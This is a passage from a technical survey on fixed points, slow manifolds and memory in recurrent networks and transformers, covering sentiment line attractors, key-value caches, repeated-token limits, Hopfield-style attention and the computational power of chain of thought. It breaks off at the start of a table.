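The displacement decays with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction of the plane and 4.3 in the other. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe the reach of a modifier as tens of tokens, which seems too high, because at those average rates only 2% and 10% of the displacement remain after ten tokens. A recurrent network has to hold "not" in its state until the word it applies to arrives. A transformer can retrieve it through attention instead, and *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports evidence that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, does so in its early layers.

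The most direct test removed the modifier directions from the state at every step of every review. The network still added up positive and negative words, but "not" and "extremely" stopped having an effect, and test accuracy fell about as far as it had with shuffled words. Removing the same number of random directions made a negligible difference. This is stronger evidence than the geometry of the line alone because it shows that the network needs the modifier directions for context but not for counting.

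Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, describe negation without any fixed points. They linearize each step around a state of zero, which gives

h(t) ≈ g(x(t)) + A(x(t)) h(t−1)

where the current word determines both the vector g and the matrix A. Expanding this repeatedly yields one term for every run of words that ends at the present one. For "not good", the two-word term is A(good) g(not). In trained sentiment networks such terms reproduced negation and intensification, and they did so better in GRUs and LSTMs than in simple RNNs. In this version the new word transforms the old state, whereas for Maheswaranathan and Sussillo the old state changes the effect of the new word. The two accounts are compatible, because an interaction between state and word can be written either way. Sun and Lu's version does need the state to stay small, and it doesn't identify the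 directions that hold the modifier.

### Rebuilding the classifier

A word's effect also depends on its position in the review. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that the GRU's learned starting state was far from the line. It lay partly in the modifier directions, where it intensified the opening words as a preceding "extremely" would. Removing that part of the starting state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews.

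The last words of a review also carry extra weight, for a different reason. A word's immediate effect on the score is larger than its lasting effect, and the surplus takes about 50 tokens to fade. The surplus comes mainly from two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens. These modes retain nothing from the start of a review, but a word's effect on them scales as λ^k after k tokens, which is still large for the last few words. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of every review, which gave the surplus time to disappear, lowered accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, or 20 reviews.

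These findings were also used to improve a bag-of-words classifier. The new version gave each of 400 modifiers a strength and a decay time, and added three extra sets of word weights that take effect after a modifier. On Yelp, this raised accuracy from 93.57% to 95.40%, closing about four-fifths of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. Adding separate weights for the beginning and end of a review raised accuracy to 95.63%, closing 90% of the gap. On IMDB, the full version scored 90.8%, better than the GRU but below the LSTM's 91.6%.

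## Slow manifolds in other trained networks, and the limits of the method

The sentiment classifiers add every word to one running total. Neuroscientists have used fixed points to explain networks that solve harder problems, such as ignoring part of the input or switching between tasks. These explanations also rely on lines or rings of fixed points, which exist only approximately in a trained network.

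### Choosing which evidence to add up

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaques to watch a field of moving colored dots and then look at one of two targets. A cue showed whether the dots' motion or their color determined the correct target. In recordings from prefrontal cortex, strong motion shifted the population's activity more when it was irrelevant than moderate motion did when it was relevant, yet the irrelevant motion barely affected the monkeys' choices. This did not fit the common hypothesis that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches prefrontal cortex.

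To look for another mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received motion, color and context signals and had to output +1 or −1. With the motion and color signals off, they found an approximate line attractor in each context, with a stable fixed point at each end, one for each choice. The context signal changes the update map, so the two lines never exist together.

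A brief pulse of motion pushed the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. The state then moved further in the same direction in the motion context, but moved back in the color context. This difference arose because the left eigenvector, which determines how much of a push the network retains, changed direction between contexts, while the direction of the line stayed nearly the same. Mante and colleagues call this eigenvector the *selection vector*.

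The earlier left-eigenvector example, where J has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), can serve as the motion context. Its selection vector is (1, 1), so the network stores a motion pulse of (1, 1), which moves along the line to (2, 0), while a color pulse of (1, −1) disappears. If the context signal changes the first row to (1, −0.5), the selection vector becomes (1, −1), and the network stores color and discards motion.

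This kind of selection does not require a line attractor. Mante and colleagues trained a network on strong evidence without noise, so it did not need to add up evidence for long. The network developed a saddle between the two choices instead of a line, and the selection vector still determined which evidence affected the choice.

It is less certain that the monkeys' brains work this way. Context could alter how much evidence is stored either by rotating the selection vector or by slightly changing the incoming signal along it. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* points out that the recordings rule out early filtering but not this slight change in the signal. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models of both kinds to prefrontal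 recordings, and the two kinds performed equally well.

### One network, fifteen tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) asked whether a network that learns many tasks learns a separate mechanism for each. In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction on a circle and, after a delay, responds in that direction. MemoryAnti is the same except that the network responds in the opposite direction. Apart from noise, the inputs are constant within each period of a trial, so each period has its own set of fixed points.

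While it waited, a network trained on MemoryPro stored the direction on an approximate *ring attractor*, a closed loop of fixed points. It also had a ring during the response, but at an angle that let the output weights read out the direction. To find out whether this was the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from its waiting value to its response value in steps of 5% and searched for fixed points at each step. They found a ring at every step, so the response ring was the first ring, rotated.

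A network trained on both tasks used the same ring for both. In networks trained on 15 tasks, several tasks that involve remembering a direction shared a ring, and two categorization tasks shared a pair of point attractors. Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable pieces *dynamical motifs*. Even much larger networks trained without noise shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

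Two experiments tested whether the motifs matter to performance. In one, silencing a cluster of units active during delayed responses impaired only the tasks with a delayed response, and the ring no longer rotated properly. In the other, networks were first trained on MemoryPro and a second task that required opposite responses. All their weights were then frozen except the one vector of input weights that signals a new task, and that vector was trained on MemoryAnti. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as networks already trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks never trained on opposite responses learned it more slowly.

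The method is better at showing that two tasks share a motif than at showing that they don't. An unbroken path of fixed points between two inputs is good evidence that the tasks share one. If the path breaks, a different path between the same inputs might still be unbroken, and Driscoll and colleagues note that nobody can check every path.

### Why an exact line breaks

An exact line or ring of fixed points is fragile. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other:

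x₁′ = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊

x₂′ = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

Here [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Every state on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point. The eigenvalues are 0 along the segment and −2 across it, so the network can store any value of the difference d = x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1.

If the strength of the inhibition is a instead of 1, the brackets contain 1 − ax₂ and 1 − ax₁. Subtracting one equation from the other gives d′ = (a − 1)d while both brackets are positive. If a is 0.99, d shrinks, and every state ends up at a single fixed point where the two units are equal. If a is 1.01, d grows until one unit silences the other, which leaves two attractors with a saddle between them. If a stays at 1 but one unit's constant input increases by 0.01, there is no fixed point in the middle of the segment, and the state slides slowly to one end.

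A line of fixed points needs an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and almost any change to the weights moves that eigenvalue away from zero. Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem. It is serious for theories of memory because the strengths of real synapses fluctuate constantly. Rings have the same weakness. When Ságodi and colleagues made small random changes to the weights in a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, the ring collapsed into 2 to 12 isolated fixed points.

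### What survives

With a at 0.99, the stored difference decays slowly, losing about 10% of its value in 10 units of time and 95% in 300, whereas a push away from the segment mostly dies out within one or two units.

Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to show that this is typical. If a continuous attractor is bounded and attracts strongly from the sides, then after any sufficiently small and smooth change to the dynamics, a curve or surface of the same shape remains close to where the attractor was. It still attracts nearby states, and states on it stay on it, except perhaps at its edges. These states may now drift slowly along it, so it is called a *slow manifold*.

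The speed of the drift limits the memory error. Averaged over all the stored values, the distance between the state and its starting point after time t is at most

t × (the highest speed anywhere on the manifold)

In the example with a = 0.99, the bound on the average error is about 0.07 after 10 units of time, and the actual average is about 0.03. The bound is useful only for short periods, because after about 200 units it exceeds the length of the whole segment.

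Ságodi and colleagues also trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to remember or update an angle. The trained networks had ring-shaped slow manifolds, usually with stable fixed points and saddles alternating around the ring. Over the 256 steps used in training, the memory error stayed within the bound. Over much longer periods, each remembered angle drifted to a nearby stable point, so networks with more stable points made smaller errors. Networks that perform equally well over 256 steps can therefore differ greatly in their later performance.

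They propose four conditions under which a network's memory must be close to a continuous attractor:

1. Each remembered value has its own pattern of activity, and similar values have similar patterns.
2. The remembered value drifts no faster than some fixed limit.
3. Small random disturbances to the state do not grow.
4. The memory also tolerates small changes to the dynamics, such as noise in the weights.

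If all four hold, some adjustment no larger than the drift speed would turn the slow manifold into an exact continuous attractor. This justifies calling the sentiment network's leaking total a line attractor, as long as the leak is slow compared with the length of a review. But Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the state during training, which they say ensures the last two conditions hold, so their experiments are weaker evidence about networks trained without noise.

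A network's design also affects how fast its memory drifts. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (Gu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares GRUs and LSTMs with a network that divides each unit's input by a measure of the activity around it. On a task that involved updating an angle, the GRUs and LSTMs mostly broke the ring into separate stable points and saddles, and they drifted faster.

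### Ghost points

A network can also slow down where it has no fixed points at all, as at the ghost in Sussillo and Barak's example. A system with one variable shows how long the delay lasts:

κ′ = r + κ²

When r is negative, there are fixed points at −√(−r) and √(−r). They merge when r reaches zero and vanish when r is positive. If r is slightly above zero, the state takes about π/(2√r) units of time to escape from κ = 0, or about 16 units when r is 0.01 and 157 when r is 0.0001.

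*Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) defines a *slow point* as a point where the speed has a nonzero local minimum. A *ghost point* is a slow point that also attracts from every direction except the direction of travel.

Dinc and colleagues studied a task in which the output must stay at 0 for a time T and then switch to 1. A ghost can time this switch if r is roughly proportional to 1/T². They also found that ghosts appeared in small trained networks just before the networks suddenly learned a memory task. An analyst who kept only exact fixed points would miss these ghosts.

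Ghosts are also awkward to linearize. The gradient of ½|F|² is JᵀF, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. This gradient is zero at a minimum, so if F is not zero there, J must have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The linear approximation therefore cannot explain how the state speeds up as it leaves, because that depends on the quadratic term in the expansion of F.

### Beyond isolated fixed points

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) make three criticisms of the standard method in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*. First, researchers choose by hand how slow a point must be to count as a slow point. Second, linear approximations hold only near fixed points, and Marraffa and colleagues say they don't hold around slow points at all. Third, no linear approximation can reproduce several isolated fixed points, a stable cycle, chaos or the transitions between them. These criticisms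 are fair except for the claim about slow points, which is too strong because Sussillo and Barak gave conditions under which the approximation works there for perturbations of intermediate size.

Their alternative starts from a fixed point but also describes motion farther away. In a linear system, a state on the plane spanned by the slowest eigenvectors never leaves that plane. In a nonlinear network, the plane becomes a curved surface, and the smoothest such surface is called a *spectral submanifold*. Marraffa and colleagues simulate the network, fit the surface to the simulated states, and fit a polynomial equation to the motion on it. This equation has only one or two variables, but it can have several fixed points or a cycle.

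They applied this to three networks on tasks that earlier researchers had explained with fixed points.

- **Context-dependent decisions.** With the evidence held constant, one variable was enough to reproduce the choices of a 100-unit network. Its equation has an attractor for each choice and an unstable point between them. Changing the evidence moves the unstable point, so that the starting state falls in the basin of the correct choice. With the evidence off, the "line attractor" is a slow curve leading to a stable fixed point.
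- **The sine wave.** The two-variable equation has a stable cycle, which accounts for the size of the wave as well as its timing. The cycle's frequency is 1.92 Hz, against 1.91 Hz in the full network.
- **The ring in MemoryPro.** The ring consists of one stable and one unstable fixed point joined by two arcs. If the network waited long enough, almost every remembered direction would drift to the same one.

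Marraffa and colleagues' account of decisions differs from that of Mante and colleagues partly because Marraffa and colleagues treated the evidence as a steady input, while Mante and colleagues studied brief pulses. In the task, the evidence fluctuates around an average, so both accounts are incomplete. The new method also still relies on the researcher to choose the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial, and to know roughly where at least one fixed point is.

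For networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, researchers can avoid the speed threshold. SCYFI, the algorithm in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, starts with a guess of which units are active at each step of a cycle and solves the resulting linear equations. If the solution has the same active units as the guess, the cycle is real and its location is exact. Otherwise, SCYFI uses the solution's pattern of active units as the next guess. A network with M units has about 2^(Mk) possible patterns for a cycle of k steps, but in tests on two-unit networks the search time grew only about linearly with k. In a network trained on the voltage of a rat or mouse neuron, SCYFI found a 39-step cycle that corresponds to the neuron's spikes. SCYFI has been proven fast only for networks with small weights, and a search of limited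 length can miss cycles.

*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to the borders between basins. Near a saddle, the states that flow into it form a flat surface, which the eigenvectors give directly. The algorithm samples points on this surface, runs them backwards into neighboring linear regions, fits a new piece of surface there, and repeats. In a 15-unit network trained to choose between two options, the two attractors were at distances of 0.34 and 0.32 from the border, so neither choice was much easier to disturb than the other. The method can also prove that a network is chaotic, because chaos must occur if the surface of states that flow into a saddle crosses the surface of states that flow out of it.

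That algorithm needs an update map that can be run backwards, so Eisenmann and colleagues add a penalty during training to encourage this. The algorithm also fails to describe surfaces that fold into fractals, and it misses any border whose saddle the initial search did not find. Neither algorithm works on standard LSTMs or GRUs, because their gates are smooth rather than piecewise linear.

Driscoll and colleagues warn that fixed points may not describe a network well if its input changes continuously. A network that reads text receives a new input at every step, so even a complete map of its fixed points and basins for one input shows only what it would do if that input stayed the same.

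## What a standard transformer keeps from one token to the next

A transformer applies the same weights at every token, as a recurrent network does. Oren and colleagues argue that it is a recurrent network, with the key-value cache as its state. The cache qualifies as a state because it and the future tokens together determine everything the model computes next. But the cache cannot be a fixed point, because every new token makes it larger.

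### The cache as a state

Oren and colleagues define a network whose state at step t is a matrix with g(t) rows, where g(t) is always 1 in an ordinary recurrent network and equals t in a transformer. They measured the cache of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B at 2.18 gigabytes after 4,096 tokens, so each token adds about half a megabyte.

New tokens don't change the old entries in the cache, so if a transformer loses track of an early word, the loss must occur when later tokens read the cache.

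Holding the input constant is also hard. Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for the line attractor with the input set to zero, but a transformer has no equivalent of zero input. Even a blank token adds a key and a value to the cache, and an all-zero key still receives attention because softmax turns its score of 0 into e⁰ = 1. If ten tokens all have scores of 0, adding another with an all-zero key lowers the weight of each from 1/10 to 1/11.

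Rotary position embeddings, which many models use, cause another problem. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Each new token leaves every old token one step further from the newest one. We can make the update map the same at every step by counting positions backwards from the newest token, but then each step rotates all the stored keys, so even the old part of the cache changes.

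### What happens if the cache is truncated

Suppose the program keeps keys and values for only the last k tokens at each layer, counts positions back from the newest token, and feeds in the same token at every step. The first layer's keys and values depend only on the token, so after k steps its cache holds k identical entries and its output stops changing. The second layer's cache then fills with identical entries over the next k steps, and each later layer does the same in turn. In a model with L layers, the whole cache reaches a fixed point after about kL steps, whatever it held at the start.

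Eigenvalues are a misleading measure of this memory. Every perturbation disappears within about kL steps, so some power of the Jacobian is the zero matrix and all its eigenvalues are zero. By the formula for time constants, a perturbation should then vanish within a single token, but the window keeps each token unchanged for k steps. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) is a small example. It moves a perturbation of (0, 1) to (1, 0) in one step and deletes it in the next. Such matrices are an extreme case of non-normality.

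A plain window works poorly in practice, and programs do much better if they also permanently keep the cache entries for the first few tokens. Any change to those entries would persist forever, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The cache then has a continuous set of fixed points, one for each possible content of the permanent entries. The program achieves this by copying the numbers, whereas a recurrent network needs finely tuned weights. But the permanent entries cannot add up evidence, because later tokens don't change them.

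Oren and colleagues propose a more flexible rule called TOVA. Once the cache is full, TOVA drops whichever token receives the least attention from the current one. How long a token stays therefore depends on how much attention it receives from later tokens. With a cache of 512 tokens, the average token in a sample of book excerpts lasted 481 steps, possessive endings lasted 1,393, and the first token stayed to the end.

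TOVA came within 0.4 points of the full model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a collection of books while using an eighth of the 4,096-token cache. It needed half the cache to answer questions about research papers. Oren and colleagues conclude that transformers often behave like networks with a bounded state. That seems fair for predicting the next word, but less so for finding a particular detail. The bounded state is also very large by the standards of recurrent networks. 512 tokens take up 0.28 gigabytes, or more than 100 million numbers at two bytes each.

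In general, the key-value cache can only be compressed so far. *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (2025) cites a proof that standard attention needs memory proportional to the number of tokens. As a compromise, *Key-Value Means* (2026) proposes a layer that combines an exact window of recent tokens with a compressed memory that can still grow.

### What happens if one token repeats forever

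When the full cache is kept, repeating one token is the closest equivalent to a constant input. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove that if k opening tokens are followed by n copies of one token, the model's representation of the last copy approaches, as n grows, the representation it would have if that token were the entire text. So the output converges even though the cache keeps growing, and its limit doesn't depend on the opening tokens.

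The reason is that softmax spreads attention over more and more copies. In a single layer, before the MLP, the distance from the limit is at most

2rk·e^δ / n

where r is the length of the longest value vector and δ limits how unevenly the head can distribute its attention. The published proof extends this to many layers as if each later layer read only the last position, which it does not. The conclusion still holds, because most of the earlier copies are also close to the limit, but the bound may shrink more slowly in deeper layers, by a logarithmic factor per layer.

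This limit resembles a fixed point whose basin includes every opening text, but no eigenvalue describes the rate of approach to it. If an error shrinks like 1/n, going from 100 copies to 200 only halves it. An eigenvalue of 0.99 would reduce the error by 63% over those 100 steps, and would reduce the remaining error by 63% over the next 100.

In LLaMA-2, Yona and colleagues found that the output of the first attention layer came close to the single-token output within 500 copies. The model normally gives the first token of a text very large activations, and later layers direct surplus attention to it. After enough copies, the repeated tokens therefore also get very large activations, and the model's output can turn into unrelated text. The number of copies needed ranged from 450 in one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 4,000 in Llama 3 8B, and some words never had this effect.

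*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding one more copy of the last token makes less and less difference as a text gets longer, provided that position information fades with distance. At some length the difference becomes too small for the computer's number format, and the model cannot tell the text with the extra token from the one without it. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, Google's Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first and it had to report the first digit. A recurrent network with a fading memory should do better on the last digit. Barbero and colleagues attribute Gemini's better performance on the first digit to the structure of attention, which gives information from early tokens more paths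 to the final position.

### A running average instead of a leaking total

A simple attention head makes the contrast with recurrent memory precise. Suppose the head gives every token the same weight. After t tokens, its output m(t) is the average of the value vectors v(1), …, v(t). Since t·m(t) = (t − 1)·m(t−1) + v(t), dividing by t gives

m(t) = m(t−1) + (v(t) − m(t−1))/t

This running average looks like a recurrent network with a small state, but its gain is 1/t, which shrinks at every step. The tenth token, for example, moves the average a tenth of the way towards its own value. Adding the token count t to the state would make the update rule the same at every step, but t grows forever, so there would still be no fixed point.

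The recurrence also shows what remains of each word at the end of a text with T tokens. The word at position s enters with weight 1/s. Each later step j multiplies that weight by 1 − 1/j, or (j − 1)/j. When we multiply these fractions from j = s + 1 to T, everything cancels except s/T. The final weight is therefore

(1/s) × (s/T) = 1/T

which is the same for every word. Early words enter with more weight, and the later steps reduce it by exactly the right amount.

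A recurrent average with a constant gain instead follows m(t) = λm(t−1) + (1 − λ)v(t), so after T words, the word at position s has weight (1 − λ)λ^(T−s). In a 175-word review, the uniform head gives each word a weight of 0.57%. With λ = 0.99, the last word has a weight of 1% and the first has 0.17%. With λ = 0.999, the slowest eigenvalue in the Yelp LSTM, the first word has 84% of the last word's weight. The two kinds of memory therefore hardly differ for a typical review. Over 5,000 words, the first word has less than 1% of the last word's weight, while the uniform head still weights all words equally.

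A running average is not enough for most heads, because their attention is not uniform. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) writes a head's output as a fraction, with a weighted sum of values on top and the sum of the weights below. Each weight is the exponential of the dot product of a query and a key. A new query changes all the weights, so the model has to keep the individual keys and values, not just their totals. Linear attention avoids this by replacing the exponential with a simpler function.

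### How transformers add up sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, with positive words at one end and negative words at the other. They used five methods to find this direction and got similar results, although some methods worked better than others in causal tests. For these tests, they ran Pythia-1.4B on pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped the values along the direction at one layer. With the best method, the swap reversed the model's sentiment prediction in 53.5% of cases, compared with less than 1% for a random direction.

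Some attention heads collect sentiment from earlier words and store it at punctuation marks and certain nouns, where other heads read it. The model has a sentiment direction, but it does not carry one value along that direction from word to word, as a network with a line attractor would. GPT-2's circuit for simple film reviews has nine attention heads and stores sentiment at the second occurrence of the word "movie". Heads at the final token read from this word as well as from the original adjective and verb.

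To measure how much the stored copies matter, Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and had it predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. They held the attention patterns fixed and replaced value vectors with those from a story with the preferences reversed. Replacing only the vectors at the commas after the preferences weakened the correct prediction by 37%, and replacing only those at the words before the commas weakened it by 38%.

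The model relied more on punctuation when more irrelevant text followed each preference. Changing the period at the end of the sentence had 0.29 times the effect of changing the words before it when there was no irrelevant text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 irrelevant tokens.

The pattern also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. These results show that the model uses sentiment stored at commas, but each comma could hold either the sentiment of its own clause or a running total for the text so far.

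More recent work also gives evidence against a single persistent value. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These directions represent the emotion relevant at the current token and do not by themselves track any character's emotional state over time. The model can recover that state by attending to earlier tokens. A single direction may also not be enough to represent sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the representation also varies with how a text uses sentiment, by comparing positive and negative descriptions of the same event.

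### Remembering a single bit

Averaging works well for sentiment, where most words contribute a little. A flip-flop is harder for attention because only the latest instruction counts. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) turns the flip-flop into a language. Each string is a series of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a bit. After "read", the model has to produce the bit that followed the most recent "write". In "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0.

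They trained models on strings of 512 tokens in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore", then tested them on sparse strings, with 98% "ignore", and dense strings, with 10%. In the sparse strings, writes are on average about 100 instructions apart, compared with 10 in training.

An LSTM with one layer and 133,000 parameters made no errors on these tests in any of 100 training runs. The main transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters and trained on 20 times as many strings. Transformers like it made essentially no errors on strings like those in training, but they made occasional errors on the sparse and dense strings, at rates that varied greatly from run to run. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in all. Larger models, more data of the same kind and many forms of regularization helped to varying degrees, but none reliably eliminated the errors. Adding sparse and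 dense strings to the training data worked far better, and 6 of 25 such runs had no detectable errors.

Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do the task. One difficulty is that softmax dilutes attention in long texts. Suppose a head scores the correct position 6 points above all the others. With T positions, the correct one gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + T − 1), which is 98% when T is 10 but only 44% when T is 512. Training the heads to focus more sharply reduced errors by about a factor of ten, but a sharply focused head can also focus on the wrong "write". This may help explain the errors on dense strings, where the correct position is close by but has many competitors.

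A recurrent network can solve the task with two attractors, one for each value of the bit. Between writes, its dynamics correct small errors at every step. A transformer has to find the right "write" again at each "read", and succeeding at one read doesn't make it more likely to succeed at the next. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) similarly argues that a recurrent network has to reprocess its memory at every step because its state has a fixed size, whereas a growing cache doesn't require this.

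Researchers still use the task to compare designs. *PaTH Attention* (2025), for example, uses it as one test of a position encoding that depends on the content of the text. Ordinary language models make similar errors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which models had to report a value given earlier and chose the wrong one, often because it was more recent. In Qwen2.5-3B, a linear classifier could recover the correct value from the final layer in 74% of these cases, against 2% by chance, so the model often had the information but did not use it. Restating the correct value near the question raised the number of right answers in a long-distance test from 0 to 399 out of 400. A model can sometimes do this itself by restating the value in its output, which then becomes part of its input.

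### Attention as memory retrieval

The closest link between attention and attractors lies inside a single head. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a continuous version of the Hopfield network, which stores patterns as attractors. If the columns of a matrix X are the stored patterns and ξ is the present state, the update is

ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

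where β is a number that controls how sharply the network chooses between patterns. This is also the formula for attention, with ξ as the query and the patterns as keys, except that attention then multiplies the result by a separate value matrix. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeated updates never increase a quantity they call the energy, and that the energy converges to its value at a fixed point.

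Suppose two patterns, x₁ and x₂, have length 1 and are at right angles, and β = 4. The query 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ then has scores of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Softmax gives x₁ a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69, so the new state is 0.69x₁ + 0.31x₂. Further updates raise the weight of x₁ to 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97, and it settles at about 0.98.

This is a flip-flop, with an attractor near each pattern and a fixed point halfway between them. The halfway point is a saddle because the Jacobian there has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. At each attractor, the larger eigenvalue is about 0.17. If β falls below 2, the saddle and both attractors merge into one stable fixed point at the average of the two patterns. With more patterns, there can also be fixed points that average a group of similar patterns.

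A standard attention head performs only the first update. In the example, its output has a weight of 0.69, well short of the attractor. The next layer does not continue the process, because it has its own weights and keys, and because the model adds the head's output to the residual stream instead of using it as the new query. A standard transformer never repeats the head's update, so the fixed points describe only where the head would end up if the update were repeated.

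One update can be enough if the patterns are far apart or β is large. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the error after one update shrinks exponentially as the patterns become better separated. In the example, raising β to 20 gives a weight of 0.98 immediately. But many trained heads don't pick out a single pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues examined BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, and counted how many tokens account for 90% of a head's attention. In the lower layers, many heads typically spread that 90% over more than half the tokens in the text, so they are closer to the uniform head than to a memory that retrieves one item.

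Stopping after one update can be an advantage. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) trained a single attention layer to clean up a noisy vector using other examples in the prompt (*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*). The layer learned to take one step downhill on an energy function defined by those examples, which gave better answers than going all the way to a stored example or another local minimum. The best estimate may lie between the examples, in which case further updates would move the state away from it.

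## Generated text as a recurrent state

Within a transformer, information moves only upward through the layers. Attention at one layer can read what was stored at that layer for earlier tokens, and it passes its result to the layers above. Only the sampled token returns to the bottom of the stack, where the next pass starts from it. A standard transformer can therefore feed the result of a finished pass back through all its layers only by generating text.

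### What one pass cannot do

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass performs a bounded number of sequential steps, however long the text is. A longer text only gives each layer more work to do in parallel. Theorists formalize this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, each can read any number of inputs, and their number can grow at most polynomially with input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. These proofs allow the number of bits in each stored number to grow logarithmically with the text's length.

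TC⁰ includes many problems because majority gates can count. If a text lists each time someone flipped a light switch, whether the total is odd or even determines if the light ends in a different state from the one it started in. Tracking objects as they are rearranged is harder because the order of the moves matters. Suppose balls A, B, C, D and E are in boxes 1 to 5, in that order.

- Swapping boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, gives BACDE and then BCADE, so ball A ends up in box 3.
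- Swapping 2 and 3 first gives ACBDE and then CABDE, so ball A ends up in box 2.

Counting the swaps does not distinguish these two cases. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so one way to save time is to combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, and doubling the list adds one more, so the required depth grows slowly with the length of the list.

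*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses this problem to define hard *state tracking*. The five-ball problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. If TC⁰ contained the five-ball problem, it would contain all of NC¹. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NC¹, but nobody has proved this. Constant depth is enough for four balls. A recurrent network needs only one layer for five balls because it applies its update map once per swap, and simple recurrent networks learned to track five balls with one layer in the paper's experiments.

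*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an unconditional proof by Chen and colleagues (2024) that a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if the product of its number of heads, the size of each head and its bits of precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the prompt. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even a product of 2 would require a prompt of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, and the theorem does not apply to prompts of ordinary length.

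In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to compose a list of permutations of five items, giving the running result at every position. Models with 2, 4 and 8 layers were correct up to about the 8th, 30th and 110th permutation, respectively. Quadrupling the number of layers extended the range about fourteenfold, which suggests that the models combined permutations in groups instead of one at a time.

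### What written steps add

A model that writes BACDE after the first swap and BCADE after the second only has to apply one swap at each step. Every pass is shallow, but n passes can perform n steps in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. For any circuit with T gates, a transformer of constant depth can compute one gate per written token. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the text, and the feedforward network computes the output. Later passes can read that output from the text instead of recomputing it, so the depth needed for each pass doesn't grow with the depth of the circuit.

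Li and colleagues also trained transformers on the five-item problem. Without intermediate text, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the chance level for five items. They gave one group of models the partial results as training targets but did not let the models read them back. These models did not solve the task well either, so the extra training information alone does not explain the benefit of a chain of thought.

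How much computational power a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on how many it writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that a transformer that writes t tokens can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, does in t steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce those t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

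| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
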